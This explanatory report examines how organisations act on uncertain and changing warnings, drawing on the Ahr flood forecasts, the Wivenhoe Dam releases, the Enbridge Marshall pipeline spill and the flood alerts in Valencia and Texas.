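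Outages can worsen existing illnesses and spoil food even when the grid handles them well. Edison's rules allow it to delay a shutoff if firefighters need electric water pumps or people are still evacuating.

Edison International (2026), the utility's parent company, said in a July 2026 financial filing that its equipment was probably associated with the fire, but that it expected to show it had acted as a reasonable utility would. Its critics may still prove that it did not. Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reports that the first trial is due in late January 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026) reports that a criminal investigation was continuing in November 2026.

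Whatever the courts decide about the wind threshold, Edison could have made the idle line safer without cutting anyone's power by repairing the grounding, clearing the brush or taking the line down. It revised its grounding instructions within weeks of the fire. In February 2026 the state's wildfire-safety regulator, Energy Safety (2026), approved the company's new fire plan but told it to explain more fully how it removes lines, particularly idle ones, in the most dangerous areas.

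## How can operators act on a forecast that is uncertain and keeps changing?

Operators can act on an uncertain forecast by deciding in advance how likely a harmful outcome must be before they take each step, and by taking the cheaper steps first. To do that, they need the range of possible outcomes, not just a single published number. They also need to know what they will do if the number falls, because a lower forecast can still justify the same action.

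### From 20 weather forecasts to one line

The floods of July 2021 killed 135 people in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate and devastated the valley of the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine. *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022), the state environment agency's report on the floods, explains how the agency's forecasters worked. They started with one detailed rainfall forecast from the German weather service and an ensemble of 20 others, all counted as equally likely. A computer model of the catchment, including its slopes, land use and current soil moisture, then turned each rainfall forecast into a curve of the river's level over time.

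With 20 curves, anyone can estimate a probability by counting. Suppose a town starts to flood at 4 metres. Twelve of the curves peak below 4 metres, five between 4 and 5, and three above 5. The chance of flooding is 8 in 20, or 40 percent, and the chance of a peak above 5 metres is 15 percent. A curve from the middle of the set peaks below 4 metres, so if the forecasters publish only that curve, the town looks safe.

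The full set also lets people with different costs make different decisions. By the cost-loss rule, a campsite owner who can move the caravans for a twentieth of what a flood would cost should move them if the chance of flooding is 40 percent. A hospital that floods only when the water rises above 5 metres should wait if the chance of that is 15 percent and evacuating would cost a quarter of the loss it prevents.

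For small rivers like the Ahr, the agency published one dotted line covering up to 24 hours. It called this an "estimate" rather than a "forecast" because predictions for small rivers are less reliable. Readers could tell from the label that the line might be wrong, but not by how much. The agency has since said it will add a band showing the uncertainty.

A forecast's uncertainty band can also be too narrow. On the morning of 14 July, the forecasters tried three weather forecasts for Rosport, on the river Sauer, and got predicted peaks almost 4 metres apart. The highest, about 9 metres, was above all 20 ensemble curves and came from a weather forecast that a newer run had already replaced. The river peaked at 9.67 metres. Someone who trusted the newest forecast or prepared for the highest ensemble curve would have expected too little water.

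### The Ahr on 14 July 2021

On 14 July the agency published ten estimates of the peak at Altenahr, a village on the Ahr, ranging from 225 to 707 centimetres. The table gives the main estimates and the agency's colour-coded warnings for the whole Ahr area.

| Local time | Forecast peak at Altenahr | How the agency sent it, or what else it issued |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 225 cm | Website |
| 11:17 | | Red warning: a flood larger than the 20-year flood |
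| 15:26 | 519 cm | Website, and an email to the district giving "above 500 cm" |
| 17:17 | | Purple warning, the highest: larger than the 50-year flood |
| 18:25 | 406 cm | Website and email |
| 19:57 | 530 cm | Website only |
| 20:43 | 692 cm | Website only |
| 21:26 | 681 cm | Email |
| 22:24 | 707 cm | Website only |

The river peaked at roughly 1,000 centimetres at about 02:00. The flood destroyed the gauge, so the agency worked out the height from the marks the water left. *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Mohr, Ehret and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar reconstruction of the flow from debris lines on buildings, gauges upstream and the rainfall.

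The forecasters lowered their estimate at 18:25 mainly because a new weather forecast predicted less rain over the Ahr. A gauge upstream had also failed. The new estimate of 406 centimetres was still well above the 100-year flood, the level the river was expected to reach once a century on average, according to the statistics of the time. It was also 35 centimetres above the highest level measured since records began in 1946. The purple warning stayed in force. The drop of roughly a metre mattered for deciding which streets to clear, but not for deciding whether to prepare for the worst flood on record.

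The drop from 519 to 406 centimetres was also small compared with the uncertainty. The peaks predicted by the 14:00 ensemble run spanned more than 350 centimetres, over three times the drop, solely because its members used different rainfall forecasts. An official who could see that range would have had little reason to relax until its upper end fell below the level that mattered.

The way the agency sent its forecasts may have made the lower figure more prominent. After a flood in 2016, the district had asked for an automatic email whenever the forecast passed a set level. These emails went out only with the routine forecasts, every three hours, so the latest figure in the district's inbox was 406 between 18:26 and 21:26, while the figure on the website rose to 530 and then 692. The district should also have received email copies of the red and purple warnings, but a programming error prevented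 them from being sent.

Berkler and colleagues consider that error minor because the website and a phone warning app both worked, which is reasonable if officials were checking them. Anyone who relied on email would have seen the forecast fall without seeing the highest warning. The agency's report covers what the agency sent rather than how the district used it, so it doesn't show whether the 406 figure delayed an evacuation.

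Publishing the whole ensemble would have helped, but it would not have revealed a 10-metre flood. The rainfall forecasts were too low, with the middle of the ensemble at 45 to 65 millimetres over 12 hours until that morning, but about 100 fell. The river also rose about 7 metres in six hours that evening. The forecast published at 18:25 started from conditions at 17:00, and at that average rate the river would have risen more than 1.5 metres in between.

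Part of the error came from floating debris that blocked the bridges, so water backed up behind them and then surged downstream when they gave way. The agency estimates that this added 2 to 3 metres to the peak at Altenahr, which would otherwise have been 7 or 8 metres, close to the late-evening forecasts. The forecasting model cannot calculate such blockages. Engineers can only work out worst cases beforehand, and emergency coordinators would then have to add these to the forecast.

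Earlier, on 10 July, the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) gave a 22 percent chance of a flood larger than the 20-year flood on the Rhine in Germany. Press reports wrongly applied this to the whole Rhine basin, which includes the Ahr. The Ministerium für Klimaschutz, Umwelt, Energie und Mobilität's reply to the state parliament, *European Flood Awareness System* (2022), pointed out that the message covered only the river Rhine and did not indicate a flood on the Ahr. The Rhine then reached only 2- to 10-year flood levels. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because a flood given a 22 percent chance should not happen nearly four times in five.

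EFAS sent a flash-flood notice covering the Ahr on 13 July. The notice gave a high probability of extreme rain but no river levels, and the state agency says that many such notices are false alarms and that many flash floods occur without one.

### Should Wivenhoe Dam have released water before the rain?

Dam engineers can respond to a flood forecast by making room for the water, which officials on the Ahr could not do. In January 2011, the engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, had to decide how much water to release before heavy rain arrived. The floods across Queensland that summer killed 35 people and damaged or destroyed 30,000 homes and businesses, according to Claims Journal's *Australian Flood Inquiry Faults Dam Operator* (2012).

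The dam stores drinking water, which is best done with a full reservoir, and also holds back floods, which is best done with an empty one. Its normal full level is 67 metres, and it can hold about 1,160 million cubic metres of floodwater between that level and 75.5 metres. If the water rises just above 75.5 metres, sections of the embankment are designed to wash away, and the engineers then lose control of part of the flow.

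The engineers' manual put the safety of the dam first, then the protection of the city, then keeping rural bridges open. They had to choose a strategy by predicting how high the reservoir would rise. The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) quotes the instruction to use "the best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available at the time". In practice the engineers read the forecasts and sometimes estimated what might follow, but they usually ran their model only on "rain on the ground", meaning rain that had already fallen.

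The difference can be large. The court worked through an example for the night of 9 January, when the reservoir stood at 69.44 metres. The table extends that example to the other inflow estimates in the judgment, showing the steady release over four days that would keep the reservoir below 74 metres, the level at which the dam's safety becomes the main concern.

| Rain included | Expected inflow (million cubic metres) | Release needed (cubic metres a second) |
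|---|---|---|
| Already fallen | 593 to 615 | 0 to 40 |
| Fallen and forecast, low estimate | 988 | 1,120 |
| Fallen and forecast, court's example | 1,200 | 1,750 |
| Fallen and forecast, high estimate | 1,288 | 1,990 |

Even the highest of these rates would have been too low. The dam was releasing 2,044 cubic metres a second by 11:00 on 10 January, but the reservoir still passed 74 metres the next morning. A four-day average is reliable only if the water arrives evenly, and most of it came in about a day and a half. To make a real difference, the engineers needed to act earlier, when the evidence was weaker.

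The next table shows what they had. The rainfall recorded is the range across the three main catchments above the dam.

| Date | Reservoir level | One-day forecast | Four-day forecast | Rain recorded that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 67.81 m | 20–30 mm | 50–150 mm | 24–28 mm |
| 8 January | 68.59 m | 30–50 mm | 100–300 mm | 11–53 mm |
| 9 January | 68.54 m | 40–60 mm | 75–300 mm | 124–210 mm |
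| 10 January | 71.95 m | 50–100 mm | 75–225 mm | 103–150 mm |
| 11 January | 74.10 m | Over 100 mm | 40–120 mm | 14–122 mm |

Averaged by area, about 335 millimetres fell from 8 to 11 January. The four-day forecast for the 8th gave good warning, although its upper end was slightly low. The one issued a day earlier was much worse, forecasting 50 to 150 millimetres when about 300 fell. One-day forecasts are usually more accurate, but the one for the 9th was less than half of what fell. It also left little time to act, because rain can take 15 hours to reach the reservoir and released water takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill, the gauge just above the city.

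The argument for releasing more water is strongest for 8 and 9 January. The engineers held releases to about 1,200 to 1,300 cubic metres a second until the evening of the 9th to keep two bridges open. Releasing 2,000 cubic metres a second would have closed the bridges without flooding the city, and by that evening it would have freed 90 to 100 million cubic metres, about 8 or 9 percent of the flood storage. That figure doesn't show how many homes the extra space would have saved.

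One argument against releasing water early is that about half the river's catchment lies below the dam. If the storm had settled there, the released water would have reached the city together with the flood from the tributaries. Releasing too much could also have wasted drinking water. Michael Manton, a meteorologist who gave evidence, thought the forecasts too unreliable to play a significant part in choosing strategies and releases, although he agreed that the engineers should have taken them into account. These are good reasons not to empty the reservoir on a four-day forecast, but weaker reasons for keeping two bridges open on 8 January, when the reservoir was already rising and the forecast had reached 100 to 300 millimetres of rain.

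On 11 January water entered the reservoir at up to 11,561 cubic metres a second, and by 19:00 the engineers were releasing 7,464 to protect the dam. Releases made up 39 to 51 percent of the peak flow at Moggill, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The dam was still holding back some of the inflow, so these percentages don't measure how much of the flood the engineers caused.

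### Why the courts disagreed about Wivenhoe

An official inquiry found in 2012 that Seqwater, the state-owned company that ran the dam, had breached the manual and used the wrong release strategy. The inquiry had already recommended a full review of the manual (McMahon, 2018, *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe dam*). A Brisbane sports shop then led a class action for about 6,870 flood victims, and in 2019 the trial judge ruled for them. He found that the engineers had systematically failed to apply a manual they had drafted themselves, rather than making mistakes "in the heat of the moment".

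The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling against Seqwater in 2021. It agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to use forecasts, including the four-day ones, but rejected the way the victims' expert had used them. He had predicted how high the reservoir would rise assuming the engineers would release no water, which led him to call for bigger releases sooner. None of the witnesses had come across a flood system that ignored releases in this way. Without that assumption, the evidence did not show that a competent engineer had to choose the higher strategies between 6 and 9 January.

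The court also applied a more lenient legal standard. The trial judge had asked whether the engineers took reasonable care. The appeal judges held that, under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. An engineer could depart from the manual, or even fail to take reasonable care, without meeting that test. Seqwater's engineers had followed a strategy set by a senior engineer from another company, SunWater, and the court did not find this unreasonable enough to meet the test.

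In April 2022 Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The New Daily, *Queensland flood victims lose High Court fight*, 2022). But SunWater and the state of Queensland had agreed to pay the victims 440 million Australian dollars to settle their own share, according to Lawyerly, and litigation funder Omni Bridgeway's page *Wivenhoe Dam* confirms that the settlement stands.

The outcome determined who had to pay, but not what the engineers should have done. The 2021 judgment does not give dam owners permission to ignore forecasts, since the court rejected Seqwater's arguments on that point.

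### Do people decide better with probabilities?

Forecasters sometimes leave out probabilities because they fear people will misunderstand them. Joslyn and LeClerc tested this concern in three experiments (*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, 2012), which used the same kind of road-salting decision as their 2015 study of false alarms. Some participants saw only a forecast of the lowest temperature. Others also saw how uncertain the forecast was, or got advice on whether to salt, which works much like a warning.

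People who saw the uncertainty estimates made better decisions overall. They salted more often when they should have and less often when it was unnecessary. They also trusted the forecast more. When the experimenters made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature became reluctant to act, and the uncertainty estimates reduced this effect.

The 2015 study supports this too, since adding a probability improved both the participants' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. One likely reason is that a forecast of a 30 percent chance of frost doesn't look like a false alarm when the night stays mild.

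These experiments are encouraging for decisions that operators make often. The participants faced many similar nights, knew what each mistake would cost and soon learned the result. An official on the Ahr had none of those advantages. The probabilities must also be reliable, and at Rosport the ensemble would have given the flood that occurred a zero probability.

### Writing uncertainty into the release rules

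Engineers can avoid some of the argument about judgement by deciding before a storm how a dam should respond to an ensemble forecast. In California this approach is called forecast-informed reservoir operations. Under conventional rules, a dam has a maximum storage level for each date in the flood season, and operators release any water above that level even when no rain is forecast. This leaves room for a sudden storm, but in a dry year nearby towns may need the released water.

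*Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multipurpose Reservoir in Northern California* (Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) tested a rule for releasing water from Lake Mendocino, north of San Francisco. The rule uses an ensemble of 61 forecasts of the river's flow over the next 15 days. A computer simulates the reservoir under each forecast and calculates the share of forecasts that would push it past a critical level. If that share is higher than the risk the managers have agreed to accept, the rule calls for releasing enough water to bring the share back down.

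For example, suppose the managers accept a 10 percent risk and nine of the 61 forecasts, about 15 percent, pass the critical level. They release water until no more than six forecasts do. If the next ensemble is drier and only four pass it, they can stop. With this rule, they can respond to each new ensemble without having to pick a single forecast to believe. People still have to choose the accepted risk, but they can do so in advance, with the towns and water users who would bear the consequences.

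Delaney and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts recreated for 1985 to 2010. On 10 May, the end of the flood season, the median amount of water in the reservoir was 33 percent higher than under the existing rules. Flooding downstream did not become markedly more frequent. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls flood releases there, has since allowed the dam's managers to use forecasts in real operations.

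The result is good evidence that forecasts can save water without a large increase in flooding, but 26 years contain few extreme floods. The method also depends on local weather and on how fast the dam can release water. Much of northern California's heavy rain comes from broad winter storms off the Pacific, which forecasters can often predict several days ahead. On the day of the Ahr flood, the weather models' predictions of which valley would get the heaviest rain were still changing. Operators of a dam there would need to accept less risk, or keep more of the reservoir empty whatever the forecast.

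## How do organisations delay or block the response to a warning?

An organisation can have a true warning for hours without acting on it. The person who sees the danger may lack the authority to respond, or a message may go unread. Managers may be busy with another threat, or may put off a decision because acting is expensive or embarrassing. In 2010, a company twice restarted a broken pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, although two of the people helping to run it suspected a leak.

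### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Indiana to Ontario, and the company ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reports that the pipe burst at 17:58 on Sunday 25 July, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Several alarms sounded within seconds. Within five minutes, software that compares the flow expected in a sound pipeline with the metered flow raised a more serious alarm.

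Each shift had an analyst to interpret the leak-detection software. The analyst on duty attributed the alarm to column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms where the pressure is low and breaks up the column of oil. Column separation is usually harmless, but it looks much like a leak on the instruments and makes the software unreliable. The alarm cleared minutes later, which reassured the operators, even though the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero and these alarms normally clear when the flow stops.

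The next shift took over soon after 20:00. Enbridge did not require a written handover. The new operator heard about the planned restart but not about the alarms, and one of his shift leaders heard about neither.

The operator restarted the line at 04:04, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. Enbridge's rules required staff to shut the line down and have someone in the field check for a leak if they could not resolve a column separation within ten minutes. The company had adopted this limit after a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, when staff in the same control room had blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour.

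This time a shift leader and the analyst told the operator to carry on. A colleague pointed out an unapproved draft procedure in which the ten minutes began only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe. After the line had run for an hour, oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end. Another of the company's procedures required staff to treat any shortfall above 10 percent as a confirmed leak.

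At 06:35 a shift leader phoned the on-call supervisor, who said they could either call it a leak or try again. The analyst said the alarm was false, and the supervisor told them to try again. The second restart, from 07:20 to 07:52, also failed. The morning shift's operator then checked the records and found the sudden pressure drop from the evening before. One of his shift leaders asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager did not think this was necessary, partly because nobody had phoned to report oil, and he was willing to let them restart the line.

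People near Marshall had been phoning the emergency services about a smell since 21:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for natural gas, found none and left without calling Enbridge. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire service had already investigated. At 11:17 a gas-company worker who had found oil near a creek rang the control room, and staff began to close valves a minute later.

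About 843,000 gallons escaped, 683,000 of them (81 percent) because of the two restarts. At the pumping rate the operator reported that morning, following the ten-minute rule would have reduced that 683,000 to about 66,000. It could not have prevented the earlier loss of 160,000 gallons.

### Rule-breaking or automation bias?

The NTSB mostly blamed the organisation for the restarts. It concluded that staff had come to accept breaking the ten-minute rule, and called this a "culture of deviance". It also found that they worked badly as a team. The analyst's job was to judge whether the alarm was valid, but he also explained its cause and proposed a remedy, and the supervisor deferred to him. Enbridge trained its operators individually and did not regularly retest its analysts, shift leaders or supervisors.

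The control room's recorded calls are strong evidence of poor teamwork. The evidence for a culture of rule-breaking is weaker. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit, but the NTSB does not count how often they did.

Other researchers blame complacency and automation bias. They argue that years of harmless alarms had taught skilled staff to ignore them, and that more training or experience would not fix this and might make it worse. The NTSB also thought that earlier false alarms had affected people's judgement. Analysts took an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per shift, and one said that column separation explained about three in five. But staff had attributed only three earlier alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. They seem to have based their expectations on other pipelines, much as the San Pedro Bay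 controllers based theirs on another alarm.

"Automation bias" describes most of this poorly, because the staff rejected automated alarms that were correct. The term does fit two details. The first shift relaxed when the alarm cleared, taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing was wrong. The analysts also accepted the software's indication of column separation, although according to their own flowchart the software was unreliable in that condition. A rupture empties part of the pipe, so the software would have indicated column separation after a rupture too.

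A simulator experiment could help separate the explanations. Some crews would see the software's indication of column separation, and others only the pressures and volumes. Each member would write down a private opinion before the crew decided what to do. If automation bias was the main cause, crews without the software's indication should recognise the rupture much more often. If teamwork was the main cause, individuals should often suspect a leak privately but go along with a restart. Company records could show how often crews had previously run past ten minutes and whether managers had objected, which would test the claim about rule-breaking.

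The operators' remarks on the morning of the spill favour the organisational explanation of the restarts. During the first restart, the operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal, at the end of the line, that the pipe had either drained or was leaking. After the second, he said it looked like a leak. The terminal operator said he had told both shift leaders and the analyst that he was worried about a leak. Both operators had read the instruments correctly, but their suspicions had no effect. But on the first evening, neither operator seems to have suspected a rupture, so automation bias explains what happened on that shift at least as well.

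The proposed remedies differ too. The NTSB wanted Enbridge to train control-room staff together twice a year and the regulator to extend its qualification rules to everyone involved in operating decisions. Those who blame automation bias would prefer leak detection with fewer false alarms, though they concede that it may cost too much on old pipelines. They also suggest that well-trained newcomers may follow rules better than veterans. The operator who suspected a leak had only about three and a half years' experience, against 29 for the one who saw the first alarms. But he deferred to his seniors, so hiring more people like him would not help unless they felt able to refuse a restart. The NTSB says Enbridge's operators could stop the flow without fear of repercussions, but it describes no similar right for a terminal operator who disagreed with restarting it.

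### The gap in the Valencia emails

At Marshall, the people who misread the warning worked for one company. In the floods that killed 230 people around Valencia, Spain, on 29 October 2024, separate public bodies held the information and the authority to warn the public. The Júcar basin authority, part of the national government, measured rain, rivers and reservoirs, while the regional government ran the emergency service that had to issue the warning. The service's staff were emergency coordinators rather than operators, and they depended on others for most of their readings.

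Much of the destruction happened along the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that runs through towns south of the city. The table draws on a chronology from MITECO, the national environment ministry responsible for the basin authority, so it gives one side's account. The last row shows the regional government's alert. Flows are in cubic metres a second.

| Time | Poyo ravine and nearby Chiva | Elsewhere |
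|---|---|---|
| 12:07 | Email: flow 264 and rising | |
| 13:42 | Notice: flow 120 and falling | |
| 15:04 | Email: flow 56 and falling | |
| 16:13 | Email: flow 29 and falling | |
| 16:26 to 17:27 | Five notices of heavy rain | 16:55: email predicts a flow above 1,000 on the river Magro |
| 17:52 | | Forata dam, on the Magro: risk of serious damage unless staff take corrective measures |
| 17:57 | Rain notice: 53 mm in an hour | |
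| 18:05 | | Forata dam: danger of failure, with no certainty of controlling it |
| 18:28 | Rain notice: 75 mm in an hour | |
| 18:43 | Email: flow 1,686 and rising | |
| 20:11 | | Regional government sends an alert to mobile phones |

The early messages describe a flood that rose and then receded. The basin authority then sent no flow figure for the Poyo for two and a half hours, during which the flow rose almost 59-fold. In that time, its automatic system generated seven rain notices for the area by comparing rainfall with fixed thresholds of 30 millimetres in an hour and 50 in four hours. The first four flow messages went out 22 to 29 minutes after the readings they reported, which suggests that people sent them by hand. If so, someone had to notice the water rising in the ravine before a message could go out.

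The regional government says the basin authority left it without information at the critical time. The basin authority's defenders reply that the authority kept sending rain notices, and that the region was responsible for watching the ravines and warning people.

The region's complaint is fair for the period up to 18:43, because the last flow it had received was low and falling, and a rain gauge cannot show how much water is in a ravine. But the rain notices were a good reason to ask for the current flow. The gap in flow reports also can't explain the 88 minutes between the 18:43 email, which reported a flow of 1,686 m³/s, and the phone alert. MITECO's record shows when that email was sent, but not whether anyone in the emergency service read it.

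Testimony and video from the regional emergency meeting explain some of the later delay. According to *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026), a senior emergency official said the alert was late because people were debating whether to tell residents to stay indoors and changing words that seemed too Catalan. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge, had said the message was a matter for technicians, but the videos show her giving instructions about its content. They also show her asking whether anyone had the phone number of the basin authority's president, then saying she did not feel like calling him.

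### The court case over the Valencia alert

The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has largely rejected the region's argument. In an order quoted in Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana* (2026), she wrote that warning the population and controlling the sources of risk were the job of the civil-protection authorities. Higher courts have also declined to pursue the national government. Crònica Camp de Túria's *La investigació judicial de la dana continua apuntant a la gestió* (2026) reports that Ruiz Tobarra has questioned the lack of surveillance of the ravines.

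The case had not reached trial by late October 2026. The judge is investigating the deaths as reckless homicide, with Pradas and her former emergencies chief, Emilio Argüeso, as suspects. In October the judge said that deaths could have been avoided if the two had done their jobs, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026). She had already extended the investigation by six months, to the end of April 2027. El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción* (2026) gives the "extreme gravity" of the case as her reason.

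Carlos Mazón, the regional president at the time, is not a formal suspect. In February 2026 the judge asked the regional high court to investigate him (Ballester, 2026, *La jueza de la dana de Valencia pide al TSJCV que investigue*), but the court refused. She then accepted that the directors of the flood plan, one of whom was Pradas, had the duty to coordinate the response (Antena 3, *La jueza de la DANA asume la decisión del TSJCV*). In *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, Marco (2026) calls Mazón a kind of "potential suspect", who has joined the proceedings while keeping his seat in the regional parliament.

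The courts will decide who is liable, as they did after Wivenhoe, but that is a narrower question than whether the arrangement was good. An agency that sees the water in a ravine rise 59-fold should be able to do more than send an email, even if the region had the whole legal duty to warn.

### Unanswered calls in Texas

On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River flooded central Texas before dawn and killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) found that nearby communities received very different amounts of notice. The weather service sent a flash-flood warning to phones around the village of Hunt at 01:14, about 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage there. It sent the phone warning for Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, at 05:34, 26 minutes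 before flood stage there.

Forecasters had already issued a river flood warning for Kerrville at 03:33, almost two and a half hours before the river there reached flood stage. But the weather service does not send that type of warning to phones, broadcasters or weather radios. Sending it could have given people two more hours' notice, although it understated the danger by predicting only moderate flooding.

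The weather service aims to give 65 minutes' notice of flash floods. Its parent agency objected that this target is an average for all flash-flood warnings, not a test of any single event. An average is reasonable for judging forecasters over a year, but Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* quotes the inspector general's reply that it would hide differences between communities. The lead times for Hunt and Kerrville average 66 minutes, which would just meet the target.

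The forecasters also needed information from the county, because the river's South Fork had no gauge upstream of Hunt and they could not tell how bad the flood was there. They began phoning at about 03:38. At 04:03 they gave up waiting and raised the warning to its highest level, using radar and rain gauges. They did not reach the sheriff's office until 04:32 or the county's emergency coordinator until 06:19.

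The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the county's two top emergency officials later told state legislators they had been asleep. The weather service's post for working with local officials had been vacant since May. Staff told the inspector general that the vacancy made no difference that night, but the investigators relied on the staff's own judgement.

Even responders who were awake needed approval to send an alert. In radio recordings obtained by CBS News, a firefighter asked at 04:22 for an alert telling Hunt residents to seek higher ground, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. The first alert went out about 90 minutes later, and some people received theirs after 10:00, Good Morning America reported.

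The officials had some reason not to expect a disaster that night, because the 01:14 warning was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020 and none of the previous eight had led to mass casualties (Kerr County Lead). *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (Keller and Boone, 2026) reports that local officials said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations.

### Did the reforms work a year later?

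After the flood, the Texas legislature passed safety rules for youth camps and paid for sirens in places prone to flash floods. In June 2026 the local river authority opened a website that combines rainfall, river levels and weather data for emergency coordinators and the public. The region flooded again in July, and two people died. The comparison below uses figures from The Texas Tribune (2026), Keller and Boone and the inspector general.

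| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 7 to 12 inches, mostly in three hours at night | Several rounds over days, often in daylight |
| Area | Small, at the head of the river | Several river basins |
| River upstream, near Hunt | 37.5 feet before the gauge stopped reporting | Much lower |
| Wireless alerts from Kerr County | None | Four, and one from the city of Kerrville |
| New county flood sirens | None | Six, of which three sounded |
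| Deaths | At least 135 | 2 |

The extra alerts are the clearest sign of improvement. The weather service said it had not changed its approach to warnings, so the increase came from local officials acting differently. Kerrville's mayor, Joe Herring, said the new website had helped crews close bridges and organise evacuations, and that this had saved lives "without a doubt".

He may be right, but comparing the death tolls does not prove it. The 2026 storm gave people days to prepare, and it did not hit on a holiday weekend, when many visitors would not have known the river. Residents also remembered the previous year, and some would probably have left early even without sirens. The river rose slightly higher than in 2025 at Comfort, further downstream, but stayed much lower upstream, where the 2025 flood did the most damage. The reforms are therefore still untested in a flood like that one.

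The new system also had gaps. Two weeks before the flood, Satija and Grunau (2026) reported in *Kerr County has new flood sirens* that the plan for when to sound the sirens was still a "work in progress". Keller and Boone found no wireless alerts from local agencies in Uvalde County, which the storms hit hard, though officials there may have used other methods. One of the two deaths was in Uvalde County and the other in Kerr County, so we can't tell from the deaths whether the alerts made a difference either.

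A river website is also useful only if somebody keeps checking it. Mallonee (2026), in *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*, describes a resident near Comfort who checked the site at midnight, saw nothing alarming and went to bed. Four hours later a neighbour phoned to say the river had risen 25 feet at a town four miles upstream.

### When one body has the data and another has the authority

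Dividing these jobs is often sensible, because a basin authority knows rivers but has no police to close roads, and a county cannot run its own weather radar. The division does not always cause delay. Texas kept it in 2026, and Kerr County's officials still responded quickly.

When one body monitors a hazard and another responds to it, the system works better if the sender explains what a reading means for the person who has to act. In Valencia, the basin authority warned at 16:55 that the Magro would carry more than 1,000 cubic metres a second within the hour, and named five towns that this flow could seriously affect. For the 18:43 message about the Poyo, MITECO's chronology records only a flow and a direction. An emergency coordinator could act on the Magro warning immediately, but acting on the Poyo message required knowing how much water the ravine could hold, which towns the water would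 reach and how soon.

Organisations can also divide authority so finely that nobody feels responsible for a decision. Under Enbridge's flowchart, analysts were to report column separation and leave the restart decision to the operator. But the operator relied on the analyst's opinion, the shift leader asked the supervisor, and the supervisor asked the analyst. Each could reasonably believe that someone better placed had ruled out a leak.

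Letting the agency that has the instruments alert the public directly would remove one handover. It might also produce more false alarms, or send people onto roads that the agency does not know are flooded. A less drastic change is for both bodies to agree beforehand on the flow that triggers an alert. Coordinators would then not have to settle the wording and the advice while the water rises.

### Messages that nobody answered

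A warning that passes through several people can easily get lost, even if each of them is fairly reliable. If there are four people in the chain, and each receives the warning and passes it on 90 percent of the time, it reaches the end only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If every sender asks for a reply, and tries a second person when none comes, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole chain about 96 percent.

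A second contact is less useful if both people are likely to be unavailable at the same time. In Kerr County at 04:00, both top emergency officials were asleep, so trying one after the other would have helped little. The weather service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon, so a duty officer required to stay awake during flood watches would have been a better second contact.

An unanswered call is more useful than an unanswered email because the caller knows it failed. The Texas forecasters knew they had not reached the county, and raised the warning themselves. They had also emailed a situation report to about 1,970 contacts at 02:45, but the sender of such an email can't tell who is awake to read it.

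Communication failed in both directions in Valencia. MITECO's chronology lists several morning calls between the weather agency and the regional emergency service in which one side could not hear the other. The agency missed two calls from the region at 16:13 and 16:14 because the forecaster was on another line. At 18:09 and 18:10 the agency rang two of the region's numbers to extend its highest warning, and nobody answered. The ministry acknowledged the email about the danger at Forata within 25 minutes, but the chronology shows no acknowledgement of the email about the Poyo.

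At Marshall, people on both sides took the absence of a call as evidence that nothing was wrong. The regional manager thought a rupture unlikely because no resident had called the company. That would have been reasonable if residents had known whom to call, but they were reporting a smell to the emergency services, who did not connect it with the pipeline. A call from Enbridge to the local dispatcher before either restart would have revealed these reports.

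### Other threats and the cost of acting

The warnings about the Forata dam arrived while the Poyo was rising, and they clearly described a possible disaster. Concentrating on the dam, which held, was understandable, as it was for the officials on Oʻahu who worried about reservoirs while a stream flooded. The mistake was that everyone focused on the dam when one person could have kept checking the other gauges. Given the timing, this probably explains the delay, though the emails alone can't show what people were paying attention to.

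The night shift at Marshall had a milder version of this problem. A pumping station upstream was out of service for an inspection, so the operator expected a difficult restart and already had an explanation when it happened.

The burden of acting on a warning also encourages people to wait. Enbridge's procedures let staff restart a line after a "false" alarm without further approval, but they needed permission from a supervisor or regional manager to restart after a "valid" one. Calling an alarm false was therefore the easier choice. This probably mattered less at Marshall, because the shift leader phoned the supervisor anyway.

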